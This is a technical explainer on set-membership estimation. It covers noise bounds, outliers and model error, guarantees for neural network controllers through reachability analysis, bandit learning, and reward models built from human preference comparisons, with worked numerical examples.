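Sometimes a noise bound is right for nearly all measurements, but an occasional reading is badly wrong, perhaps because a sensor briefly lost its signal. The engineer can then keep every model that agrees with all but at most q of the measurements, a set called a relaxed intersection. The set is valid if no more than q errors exceed the noise bound, regardless of how large those errors are or which measurements contain them.

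In the three-point example, only the third error exceeds a bound of 0.35. If we allow one outlier, we keep the values of θ that lie in at least two of the three intervals, which are those from 1.725 to 2.075. This set contains the true value of 2 and is slightly wider than the set from 1.8 to 2.1 that a bound of 0.5 gives without outliers.

The engineer now has to know the number of outliers. With a bound of 0.28, allowing one outlier gives two separate intervals, from 1.76 to 1.88 and from 2.02 to 2.04. Neither contains the true value, 2, because the first and third errors both exceed 0.28. Allowing two outliers brings 2 back into the set, but the set then runs from 1.32 to 2.58. One is the smallest number of outliers that leaves any possible values, and it is too few here. Choosing the smallest such number therefore has the same weakness as choosing the smallest noise bound that the data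 allow.

Knowing the rate of outliers does not give the engineer a maximum number of them. If each of 1,000 measurements independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, the expected number of outliers is ten. But allowing for ten is enough only about 58% of the time, and the engineer would have to allow for 15 to be about 95% sure of covering them all. The guarantee is then probabilistic, even though the method for computing the set does not use probabilities.

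### Physical limits and model error

The best source for a noise bound is knowledge independent of the data used for learning. For wind gusts, weather records and the physics of the site can supply a limit, although gusts stronger than any on record may be possible. A sensor's data sheet may state its accuracy, but human judgements come with no such figure.

The noise bound usually has to cover more than sensor error. The feasible set is built by comparing the reading with the model's prediction, so the "noise" is everything that makes them differ. *Control-Oriented System Identification* notes that the disturbance term can include random disturbances, nonlinear behaviour missing from the model, and errors in measuring the state.

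Suppose gravity exerts a torque of θ sin(x) on a pendulum at angle x, with θ equal to 1. An engineer approximates the torque as θx, which is accurate for small angles, and measures it with a sensor accurate to within 0.02. If the sensor happens to make no errors, it reads 0.199 at 0.2 radians and 0.479 at 0.5 radians. With a noise bound of 0.02, the feasible set for θ is about 0.919 to 0.999, which is not empty but excludes the true value.

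The straight-line approximation is off by 0.021 at 0.5 radians, so a correct bound for angles up to 0.5 is about 0.041, twice the sensor accuracy given on the data sheet. For angles up to 1 radian, the approximation is off by up to 0.159, so the bound must be about 0.18, nine times the sensor accuracy. The engineer can calculate these bounds only by using information about the sine curve that the simpler model leaves out.

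Model error also keeps the feasible set from shrinking. The error is the same every time the pendulum returns to a given angle, so repeating the measurement there doesn't rule out more values of θ the way it would if the error were random noise.

Noise in earlier readings creates another gap between the data sheet and the correct bound. In one of Milanese and Novara's simulations, a mass on a spring moves according to

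$$y_{t+1} = 1.8y_t - 0.82y_{t-1} + 0.0024\sin(y_{t-1}) + 0.047\tanh(3u_t)$$

Here y is the position of the mass and u is the force on it. Each position reading has an error of at most 0.025, so predicting the next reading from the previous two can produce an error as large as about 0.025 × (1 + 1.8 + 0.82), or 0.09. Milanese and Novara set the bound at 0.08, which is more than three times the maximum error of a single reading but still slightly too small. If the reading errors are independent, about one prediction in 480 will be off by more than 0.08.

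Their limit on the slope was much further off. They fitted a linear model and then assumed that the slope of the remaining function was at most 0.0024, but their equation implies that this slope reaches about 0.08 when the force is near zero. The model still simulated the system well, with a typical error of 0.091, compared with 0.262 and 0.299 for two neural networks. Good predictions therefore do not confirm that the assumptions behind an uncertainty set are true.

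*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) accounts for noisy states by calculating how far the measurement error could shift each term of the model and widening the parameter set accordingly. Without this step, the set would exclude some possible parameter values.

The robotic surface treatment method needs the rate of change of the state, and calculating this from sensor readings can magnify small errors. For example, if an engineer calculates velocity from two position readings taken 0.01 seconds apart, and each reading can be off by 1 millimetre, the velocity can be off by 0.2 metres per second.

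Counting every missing effect as noise keeps the guarantee but can greatly limit what it covers. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) compares this approach with one that keeps the known nonlinear functions in the model. In simulations, the second approach could still certify safety when the nonlinear effects were up to 188 times as large, and it certified safe regions up to 4.1 times as large. However, the engineer has to know which nonlinear functions to include and must still assume a bound on the remaining disturbances.

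## Can the guarantee reach a neural network controller?

A guarantee can cover a neural network controller if the engineer bounds the right source of uncertainty. The weights are known once training is finished, so the engineer usually doesn't need a feasible set for them. The uncertainty lies in the system being controlled, the sensors, or how closely the network copies a control law already proved safe.

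### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a drone's controller is a neural network trained to copy a slower program that plans each move. Four things could be uncertain, and a bound on one does not bound the others.

| What is uncertain | Example | What the engineer has to bound |
|---|---|---|
| The system being controlled | The drone's mass is between 1.0 and 1.2 kg | The system's parameters, or its unknown function |
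| The network's weights | Many weight settings fit the flight data | The weights that remain possible |
| The copy of a trusted control law | The network's thrust differs slightly from the planner's | The largest difference between the two |
| The network's output when its input is uncertain | The height sensor is off by up to 0.1 m | The outputs that a range of inputs can produce |

Uncertainty about a network's weights matters mostly when the network models the drone instead of controlling it. The weights then represent an unknown system, and many settings may be consistent with the data. In a finished controller, the weights are uncertain only if something changes them, such as rounding on a small chip.

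### Why a set of all possible weights is unwieldy

Suppose an engineer wants every weight setting that fits the data to within the noise bound. The definition of the feasible set and the one-line proof of validity still apply, provided that the true system is a network of the assumed size, but the shape of the set causes difficulty.

Take a network with one hidden layer of 10 units, each of which applies the function tanh to a weighted sum of the inputs. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so there are 10! equivalent orderings. And since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the engineer can reverse the sign of everything going into a unit and of the weight coming out of it, again with no effect. That gives another factor of 2 per unit:

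$$10! \times 2^{10} = 3{,}715{,}891{,}200$$

Each setting that fits the data normally has about 3.7 billion copies that fit equally well, scattered across the space of weights.

Points between two equivalent sets of weights usually don't fit the data. For example, a single unit computing tanh(2x) has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1. Its mirror image has weights of −2 and −1 and computes the same function. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, and so is the output. Robust control methods mostly need a convex set, one that contains every point between any two of its members. Any convex set that contains both versions of this unit also contains the network that always outputs zero, so an ellipsoid or polytope around the whole feasible set would be nearly useless.

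The engineer can remove the copies by requiring, for example, that the outgoing weights be positive and in increasing order. The remaining set is still curved. Suppose one unit computes v tanh(wx), and the only reading is 0.5 at x = 1, with a noise bound of 0.05. The settings w = 0.3, v = 1.72 and w = 3, v = 0.50 both fit, but their midpoint doesn't, because it gives an output of about 1.03, roughly twice the reading.

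Networks built from ReLU units, which output positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, have a further problem. Multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output. The feasible set of weights is therefore unbounded, however much data the engineer collects.

### Bounding only the last layer

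All of these difficulties come from the hidden layers. If the engineer chooses the hidden layers' weights before looking at the data and holds them fixed, the only unknowns are the weights of the last layer, the linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden layers' features. The network is then linear in its unknown parameters, like the pendulum model with its known sine function. If two heads each match every reading to within 0.5, their average does too, so the feasible set is convex again.

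Echo state networks work this way. They are recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, and the engineer generates their hidden connections largely at random. Here the network usually models the plant, the system under control.

*Data-driven control of echo state-based recurrent neural networks with robust stability guarantees* turns this into a design method. It computes the set of models compatible with the data and a bound on the measurement noise. It then solves a convex optimisation problem to find a controller that makes the closed loop stable and meets a performance target for every model in the set. Stability here means that the effect of a different starting state fades and a small change in the inputs has a limited effect. The guarantee covers the real plant only if the set contains it.

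Two papers extend the identification step. *A new approach for combined model class selection and parameters learning* (Sgadari, La Bella and Farina, 2026) searches for a suitable network structure while fitting the head. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader class of recurrent networks and divides a large plant into connected parts, each with its own small network. Both papers assume a known noise bound.

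That bound isn't enough, because the network's internal state also depends on earlier readings. Suppose a hidden unit keeps half of its old value at each step and adds the new reading. If each reading is off by at most 0.1, the unit's value can be off by 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. If the unit kept 90% of its old value, it could be off by 1.0. Both papers therefore require hidden layers in which the effect of earlier readings fades, which keeps this extra error bounded.

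To estimate the extra error, they find the smallest allowance λ that lets at least one head fit all the data, and multiply it by an inflation factor α. With η̄ as the noise bound and φ as the list of hidden values and inputs, a head θ stays in the set if

$$|y_k - \theta \phi_k| \le \alpha\lambda + \bar\eta \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\max_k |y_k - \theta_{LS}\, \phi_k| - \bar\eta}{\lambda}$$

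where θ_LS is the least-squares head. This choice of α is just large enough to keep the least-squares head in the set. But if we substitute it into the first formula, λ and the noise bound both cancel, and what remains on the right is the largest error of the least-squares head. The rule therefore keeps every head whose worst error is no larger than that of least squares. The assumed noise bound has no effect on the set, and a correct bound no longer ensures that the set is valid.

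On the three measurements from the first worked example, the least-squares fit has a maximum error of 0.383, so the rule keeps slopes from 1.917 to 1.983. It excludes a true slope of 2, as the safety factor of 1.1 did.

More data doesn't always help. Suppose x is always 1 and there are 99 readings. The rule excludes the true value about one time in eight if the total error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and more than 40% of the time if the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at ±0.5. Sgadari and colleagues describe their set as a guaranteed bound on the true parameters, but the guarantee holds only if α is large enough, and the data can't confirm that it is.

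Their method also assumes that the real system is exactly a network of the chosen family. This was true by construction in their simulation, where the system had six hidden units and 10 head weights. In one of the runs, the search recovered the system's structure, with small errors in the weights. They then used 4,000 samples from a real electronic circuit made of two filters with a diode between them. The chosen model had 20 head weights, and its simulated output was typically off by 18.1 millivolts. An exact model would have stayed within the assumed noise bound of 5 millivolts, so the chosen model is not exact, and there may be no exact model in the family.

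Ravasio and colleagues tested two larger plants in simulation. One was a chemical plant with two reactors and a separator, which had 12 physical states and six inputs. Each output had between 41 and 52 unknown head weights. The other was an irrigation network of 15 connected pools, whose combined model had 246 internal states. The table gives the average fit on new data, where 100% is a perfect match, and the training time for each part of the plant.

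| Plant and method | Average fit | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, feasible set | 85.2% | 13 s per part |
| Chemical plant, least squares | 84.0% | 0.2 s per part |
| Chemical plant, conventional recurrent network | 75.4% | about 30 min for the whole plant |
| Irrigation network, feasible set | 85.9% | 37 s per part |
| Irrigation network, least squares | 85.6% | 0.4 s per part |

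These results show that computing such sets is practical for networks with hundreds of states. But they measure the accuracy of a single model, which the method picks by drawing random heads from the feasible set and keeping the one that performs best on separate data. With 459 draws, an engineer can be 99% confident that another draw has at most a 1% chance of beating the best so far. That supports the choice of model but doesn't certify its predictions. Neither paper designs a controller for every head in the set or reports how often the set contained the truth. Ravasio and colleagues can also force the learned model to be stable, but this guarantees stability of the real plant only if the model is right.

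Ravasio and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the hidden layers may make the model less accurate than one with fully trained layers, because it has fewer free parameters. They suggest using knowledge of the plant to choose the hidden connections, for example by matching how quickly the effect of past inputs fades in the network to how quickly the plant responds.

### Bounding what the network gets wrong

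An engineer who wants a fully trained network can ignore its weights and bound its error instead. Novara's lecture slides, *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, describe the procedure. The engineer fits a model by any method, subtracts its predictions from the readings, and applies the Lipschitz bounds described earlier to the remainder, called the residual.

The two readings used for those bounds were 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.4 at x = 1, with a noise bound of 0.1. Suppose a network trained on other data predicts 1.05 and 1.35 at these two points, 1.15 at x = 0.5, and 2.2 at x = 3. The residuals at the two readings are −0.05 and 0.05. The table shows the bounds on the true function when the residual's slope is at most 0.2 and when it is at most 1.

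| Assumption | Interval at x = 0.5 | Interval at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No network, the function's slope is at most 1 | 0.8 to 1.6 | −0.7 to 3.5 |
| Network, the residual's slope is at most 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.75 to 2.75 |
| Network, the residual's slope is at most 1 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.15 to 4.35 |

The network helps only if its error changes more slowly than the true function does. The network also lets the assumed slope vary from place to place. Where the network's slope is 2 and the error's slope is at most 0.2 in magnitude, the true function's slope must be between 1.8 and 2.2. Novara gives this as the main reason for the method, since a single slope limit for the whole function must be large enough for its steepest part, even where the function is flatter.

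The calculation uses only the network's predictions, so the number of weights doesn't matter. However, bounds that rely on nearby measurements need far more data as input variables are added. The calculation gives a band around the network's predictions that contains the true system wherever the slope limit holds, but the band is narrow only near the data.

The residual's slope limit is now the weak point, and training makes it harder to check. A large network may fit every training reading exactly, which makes its residuals at those points zero. The training data then can't rule out any slope limit, even zero, although the network's output may vary sharply between readings. The engineer should therefore compute residuals from measurements not used in training. Even these can only refute a slope limit, not prove it, as the tests of the plan-checking program ForeReach showed.

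A robust controller can treat the band as a bounded disturbance, so an engineer can use a neural model of the plant inside a controller that has a guarantee. But the controller itself doesn't have to be a network.

### Copying a control law that tolerates mistakes

Model predictive control can give hard guarantees, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long on a small onboard computer. A neural network can learn from examples to copy the controller's decisions, and evaluating the network takes only a fixed number of simple operations. The copy is never perfect, so the engineer has to stop its errors from breaking the guarantee.

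Let π(x) be the input that the predictive controller would choose in state x, and π̂(x) the input that the network chooses. When the network controls a linear system, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B\pi(x_t) + \underbrace{B\big(\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi(x_t)\big) + w_t}_{\text{total disturbance}}$$

The plant behaves as if the original law controlled it under a larger disturbance. For a single input, if the network's error never exceeds η, the total disturbance is at most |B|η plus the original bound. The engineer designs the predictive law for this larger disturbance, then trains a network until its error is below η. The guarantee for the law then also covers the network.

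In the earlier example with one state, B was at most 1.1 and the disturbance at most 0.1. A network that stays within 0.05 of the law adds at most 0.055 to the disturbance, so the engineer designs for a disturbance of up to 0.155. This widens the range of possible states. Under the simple feedback u = −x, where each step multiplies the state by at most 0.3, the state settles within 0.14 of zero without the network's error and within 0.22 with it. A larger tolerance makes the network easier to train but leaves less room between the state and its limits, and if the tolerance is too large, no safe plan exists.

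The engineer still has to show that the network is within η of the law, including in untested states. Set-membership methods suit this problem unusually well because the "measurements" are computed by a program, so they have almost no noise and the engineer can generate as many as needed. Canale, Fagiano and Milanese (2009), in *Set Membership approximation theory for fast implementation of Model Predictive Control laws*, treat the predictive law as a function with a limited slope and bound the worst error of an approximation built from stored samples.

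We can apply the same reasoning to a network. Suppose the slopes of the law and the network are each at most 2, and the two differ by at most 0.01 at every sampled state. Between samples, the difference can grow by up to 4 per unit of distance. To keep it below 0.05, every state must lie within 0.01 of a sample. For one state variable between −10 and 10, this takes 1,000 samples. For four such variables, it takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

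The slope limit is easier to justify here than for an unknown plant. For a linear model with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the predictive law consists of linear pieces, so an engineer can in principle compute its steepest slope. For nonlinear systems, the law may jump from one input to another, and then no slope limit holds.

Random testing avoids the trillion samples, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) design a predictive controller that tolerates bounded errors in its input and train a network to copy it. They then simulate the network from random starting states and check that its error stays within the tolerance. They turn the share of successful runs into a guarantee with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the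 true average. About 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the true success rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many state variables the system has. Their example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables.

Such a test certifies runs whose starting states are drawn the same way as the test states. The network may still exceed the tolerance from a small share of those states, and the test doesn't identify which. The grid-based check covers every state in the sampled region, but is practical only for systems with a few state variables. Both checks also depend on the predictive law being safe for the real plant, which requires a correct disturbance bound and a valid set of plant models.

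### Following the whole loop forward in time

If there is no trusted control law to copy, as when a network learned by trial and error, the engineer can analyse the trained network directly. Like a robust predictive controller, reachability analysis computes a state tube, but it does so for a network that is already fixed. The closed loop is certified for as many steps as the tube stays clear of every obstacle.

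The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose the next state is x + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and a small network with two ReLU units chooses the input:

$$u = -0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If x is between 0.5 and 1.5, one step goes as follows:

1. The first unit outputs between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second outputs 0.
2. The input u is therefore between −1.2 and −0.4.
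3. The lowest possible next state is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.8, and the highest is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2.

This range is valid but far too wide. The upper end combines a state of 1.5 with an input of −0.4, which the network outputs only when the state is 0.5. This network always outputs −0.8x, so the next state is 0.2x + w, which is between 0 and 0.4. At every step, the interval calculation loses the link between the state and the input.

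| Steps | Width with network and plant bounded separately | Width with both bounded together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 446 | 0.25 |

The real loop is stable, and its range shrinks almost to the width of the disturbance. The separate calculation makes it look unstable.

Better methods keep the link between input and output by enclosing the network between two linear functions of its input. For a ReLU unit whose input x is between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. The upper line is too high by 0.5 at x = 0. If the input is only between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap there shrinks to 0.25. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces therefore tightens the result, but halving each dimension gives 2ⁿ pieces for n state variables, which is four pieces for two variables and 8,192 for a drone with 13.

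*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) compares six methods on a double integrator, a two-state system in which the input sets an object's acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU units each. Everett measured error by how much the area of each computed set exceeded that of the smallest box around a large sample of simulated states. An error of 1 means that the set had twice the area of the box.

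| Method | Network and plant | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | Separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set in 16 pieces | Together | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set in 16 pieces | Together | 670.26 | 12 |

Bounding the network and the plant together reduced the error most. Reach-LP took slightly less time than CL-CROWN, and its error was about 400 times smaller. Splitting the starting set cut its error by another factor of almost 50, with a quarter of a second of computing time. Still, the tightest of the six sets had 13 times the area of the box around the sampled states, for a controller with only 10 hidden units. An engineer could fail to certify a safe controller because the computed set touches an obstacle that the real system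 can't reach. Everett lists among the open problems high-dimensional and nonlinear plants, and controllers that work from camera images.

Uncertain weights make the ranges grow much faster, because each weight's range is multiplied by its input's range. If a weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is between 1 and 2, their product is between 0.9 and 2.2, and a unit in a wide layer adds up many such products. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) computes bounds on a network's outputs when its inputs, weights and biases each lie in an interval. In tests with 20 units per layer, the average width of the output range was 21 for one layer, 201 for two, 2,144 for three and about 44 billion for ten.

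The uncertainty in these tests was extreme, since Meyer drew the ends of every interval at random between −1 and 1. Narrower intervals, such as those for rounding errors on a chip, would give narrower results. Computing time was less of an obstacle, as the method handled ten layers of 100 units, with about 101,000 uncertain weights and biases, in under an hour. But the tests covered only a single pass through the network. In a control loop, the output range would feed into the plant and then back into the network.

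Uncertainty about the plant can be much easier to handle. Everett assumes that the plant's matrices are known, but in a small case we can replace them with a feasible set. Suppose the next state in the interval example is ax + u + w, and the data confine a to between 1 and 1.2. The network sets u to −0.8x, so the next state is (a − 0.8)x + w. If the state is within ±0.2, the next one is within ±0.18 for every a in the feasible set and every disturbance within the bound. Since that is inside the starting range, the state is guaranteed to stay within ±0.2 at every later step, as long as the assumptions hold. If the data allowed a to be as high as 1.8, no range would pass this test, and the engineer would need more data or a different network.

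This is the most direct way to apply set-membership estimation to a neural controller. The feasible set describes the plant, and the network's weights are fixed and known. The method is hard to scale because plants with many states and networks with thousands of units need looser enclosures, and a loose enclosure may never fit back inside the starting range.

A controller can also run a calculation of this kind while it operates. *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a ReLU network to model a robot whose dynamics are unknown. It assumes separate bounds on the network's prediction error, the sensor noise and the disturbance in the motors. At each step, the controller takes the box of states that the sensor reading allows, passes it through the network layer by layer, and adds the bound on the prediction error. It accepts an input only if the whole resulting box avoids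 the obstacles. Each ReLU unit may be off for the whole box, on for the whole box, or switch somewhere inside it, depending on the input the controller is still choosing, so the controller has to solve an optimisation problem with integer variables for every unit.

They demonstrate the method on a simulated robot in a maze and a simulated car. The basic version certifies only the next state, and there may be no safe input from that state, but they explain how to plan several steps ahead. The calculation also assumes a limit on the network's prediction error. To justify that limit, an engineer would need something like the residual bounds above, which rely on a slope limit that the data can't prove.

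## Can the guarantee reach a reward model learned from people?

An engineer can test a drone's sensors and motors to measure how large their errors get. The errors in a reward model's training data are harder to measure because they come from human judgement. If people give numbers with a known maximum error, set-membership estimation works almost unchanged. If they choose between two examples, as they often do in reward model training, a hard guarantee requires a limit on how wrong a choice can be.

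### Learning from numerical rewards

Xu and Li (2026), in *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits*, study a program that repeatedly chooses among several options. A list of features, X, describes each option, and the program sees a noisy reward only for the option it chooses:

$$r = \theta^\top X + \eta, \qquad |\eta| \le \eta_{\max}$$

One of their examples is a phone app that encourages walking. It can send one of several messages or none. The features include the time and the weather, and the reward depends on how many steps the user takes in the next half hour. The feasible set for θ is defined as before, and the one-line proof of validity still applies.

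Their algorithm, SME-OFU, follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. In each round, it does the following:

1. It reads the features of every option.
2. For each option, it finds the highest reward that any θ in the feasible set predicts.
3. It chooses the option for which this value is highest, and observes the reward.
4. It discards every θ that the new reward rules out.

Suppose the feasible set puts message A's reward between 4 and 6 and message B's between 2 and 7. The algorithm sends B because it might earn 7. If B does badly, its upper limit falls and the algorithm switches to A. Given the same set, a robust controller would choose A because it earns at least 4. Optimism therefore suits problems where a bad choice loses some reward, but not those where it causes a crash.

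Xu and Li measure performance by regret, the expected reward lost over all T rounds compared with choosing the best option every time. The true θ is always in the feasible set, so the chosen option's optimistic value is at least as high as the best option's true value. The loss in a round therefore can't exceed the difference between the chosen option's optimistic and true values, which is large only if the feasible set is wide in that option's direction. In that case, the next reward is likely to narrow the set.

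To turn this into a theorem, they enclose the feasible set, slightly padded, in the smallest possible ellipsoid. Some rewards cut deeply into the ellipsoid. With five features, each deep cut removes at least 2% of its volume. The padding keeps the volume above a minimum, so the number of deep cuts can grow only with the logarithm of T. With d features and probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; C_1 d^3 \log\!\big(C_2 d^{3/2} T\big) + C_3 d \log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1$$

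Standard methods build the set from least squares, and their limits typically grow as d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T is time. The new limit grows much more slowly with T but faster with d.

The algorithm requires only a valid bound on the noise, but the theorem also requires that the bound be tight. The noise must be independent with mean zero, and it must fall within any small distance ε of each limit with probability at least proportional to ε. Xu and Li call this assumption quite restrictive and are working on versions that learn the bound.

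The bounds don't require persistent excitation, which helps because an app can't control the weather. Suppose the feature lists of all options lie on one line through the origin. The data then can't determine the component of θ perpendicular to that line, but that component doesn't affect any option's reward.

In the simulations, the program chose among ten options with five random features each. After a short period of exploration, SME-OFU had much lower regret than two standard methods, and its results varied less over ten trials. The setting favoured SME-OFU because it was given the exact noise limits and the noise was often close to them. Even the normally distributed noise, which Xu and Li cut off at one standard deviation, fell within 10% of a limit about 7% of the time.

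The theorem's bound is far higher than the regret seen in the simulations. With uniform noise, it limits regret after 1,000 rounds to about 1.6 million, but the loss in a single round can never exceed 4.5, so the total can't exceed 4,500 anyway. The theorem improves on that simple limit only after more than 500,000 rounds. It shows how regret grows but doesn't give a developer a usable number.

### Ratings and approvals

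Xu and Li argue that bounded noise is realistic because many rewards are naturally bounded. A rating scale from 1 to 5 also bounds the noise, since no rating can differ from the expected rating by more than 4. But this bound is useless for learning, because whatever rating a person gives, the expected rating could still be anything from 1 to 5.

The same is true of any bound based only on the ends of a scale. A bound of 1 would be informative, but a single rating of 5 for an answer with an expected rating of 3 would violate it.

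The problem is more severe with approval buttons. If a user approves of an answer with probability p, the error is 1 − p when they approve and −p when they don't. Xu and Li point out that anyone who knew these exact limits would already know p, so there would be nothing left to learn. A bound of 1 is always valid, but it doesn't rule out any value of p.

### What a comparison reveals

Suppose a taxi service wants to learn how much a passenger values speed and comfort. The reward for a ride is w times its speed score plus (1 − w) times its comfort score. The weights can sum to 1 because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change any choice. The passenger answers two questions without error.

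| Chosen ride (speed, comfort) | Rejected ride (speed, comfort) | Values of w that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | B (1, 2) | at least 1/3 |
| D (1, 3) | C (2, 1) | at most 2/3 |

Ride A earns 1 + 2w and ride B earns 2 − w, so choosing A implies that 3w is at least 1. The second answer works the same way, and the feasible set runs from 1/3 to 2/3. In general, if φ lists the features of an example and w lists the weights, choosing A over B means that

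$$w^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B) \ge 0$$

This condition restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The feasible set is the intersection of all the half-spaces. If the weights also have known initial limits, this set is a polytope, as in the numerical case.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the same half-spaces to teach robots which paths people prefer. It notes that a choice gives at most one bit of information. At best, each answer halves the set of candidate weights, so ten perfect answers could narrow the range of w from 1 to about 0.001. But a question can halve the set only if the remaining candidates disagree on the answer. As the candidates close in on the true weights, the options in such questions become nearly tied, and people are least reliable when choosing between near-ties.

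Wilde and colleagues therefore let people use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one path. In the taxi example, suppose one unit on the slider stands for a reward gap of 1. A setting of 0.5 in favour of ride A then means that 3w − 1 = 0.5, so w is exactly 0.5. Choosing ride A without the slider would show only that w is at least 1/3. If the slider can be off by 0.2, w is between 0.43 and 0.57. As in the numerical case, someone still has to justify the error limit of 0.2.

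### Testing whether a robot shares a person's values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) instead uses half-spaces to check whether a robot's existing reward function leads to behaviour that is best by the human's standards. The robot's weights, w′, don't have to equal the human's, because many reward functions favour the same behaviour.

They start from the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. A robot that follows that function could do anything, so belonging to the set isn't enough to pass the test.

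Brown and colleagues exclude such cases by making the inequalities strict. In each state, they compare every action that is best for the human, a, with every inferior action, b:

$$w'^\top(\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

Here Φ_a lists the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's optimal policy. The weights that satisfy all these conditions form the aligned reward polytope. If w′ is inside it, every policy optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for its own reward function and that both reward functions are linear in the same features.

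In one simulated world, the resulting test needs only two questions to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The human's reward there is 50 for the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. One question checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

Brown and colleagues build an approximate test from people's choices when those people can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulation with a simulated human who made no mistakes, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's choices was 72% accurate.

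The pilot result doesn't show how much of the drop came from human error and how much from missing features. But human error alone can make a well-aligned robot fail a test that requires it to match every answer. If each of six human answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. Brown and colleagues can reduce this risk by leaving out questions on which the two options seem nearly equal.

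### Why ordinary mistakes empty the guarantee

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard model of how people choose, and developers often use it to fit reward models. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two options have equal reward, the person is equally likely to choose either. When their rewards differ by 1, the person picks the worse option 27% of the time. Each wrong answer restricts the set to a half-space that excludes the true weights, so the set is valid only if no answer is wrong.

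| Reward gap | Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance that 20 answers are all right | Chance that 1,000 answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 3 | 4.7% | 38% | practically zero |
| 5 | 0.67% | 87% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 99.9% | 96% |

A developer could keep only the clearest comparisons, but these are the ones whose answers were predictable, so they rule out very little.

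Wrong answers don't always produce a warning either. Suppose the passenger's true w is 0.5, but they choose ride B over ride A by mistake. The feasible set then runs from 0 to 1/3, which excludes the true value but gives no warning because the set isn't empty.

Choosing different half-spaces can't solve this problem, because under the Bradley–Terry model every answer is possible under every reward function. No answer can therefore rule out a reward function, and the only set certain to contain the true one is the set the developer started with. The model is equivalent to a person adding a random error of unlimited size to the reward gap, so no finite noise bound is valid.

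Wilde and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about real users, who may consider features the robot doesn't know, depart from the linear formula, or be unsure. They replace the hard set with normally distributed errors and a probability distribution over the weights.

### Giving each answer some slack

A developer who wants to keep the hard set has to assume that people never choose an option that is worse by more than some amount, e. Each answer then gives a weaker condition:

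$$w^\top(\phi_{\text{chosen}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}) \ge -e$$

With e = 0.6, the passenger's two correct answers leave w between 0.13 and 0.87, compared with 1/3 to 2/3 without slack. But the mistaken choice of ride B no longer rules out the true value of 0.5, because it now implies only that w is at most 0.53.

The errors don't need to average to zero. Suppose annotators overrate long answers by up to 0.3. A slack of 0.3 covers this bias, whereas a model fitted to their choices would treat length as something they truly value.

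Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, set a limit on the total inconsistency instead. Their main application is choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, where officials can compare two policies but struggle to state exact weights for fairness and efficiency. After K answers, the set contains every u, their symbol for the weights, that satisfies

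$$u^\top(x_k^{\text{chosen}} - x_k^{\text{rejected}}) \ge -\epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \epsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \epsilon_k \le \Gamma$$

Γ is the inconsistency budget. In the taxi example, if the true value of w is 0.5, the mistaken choice of ride B uses up 0.5. A budget of 0.5 is therefore just large enough to keep the true value in the set, while a budget of 0.4 gives a set from 0 to 0.47, which looks reasonable but excludes the true value.

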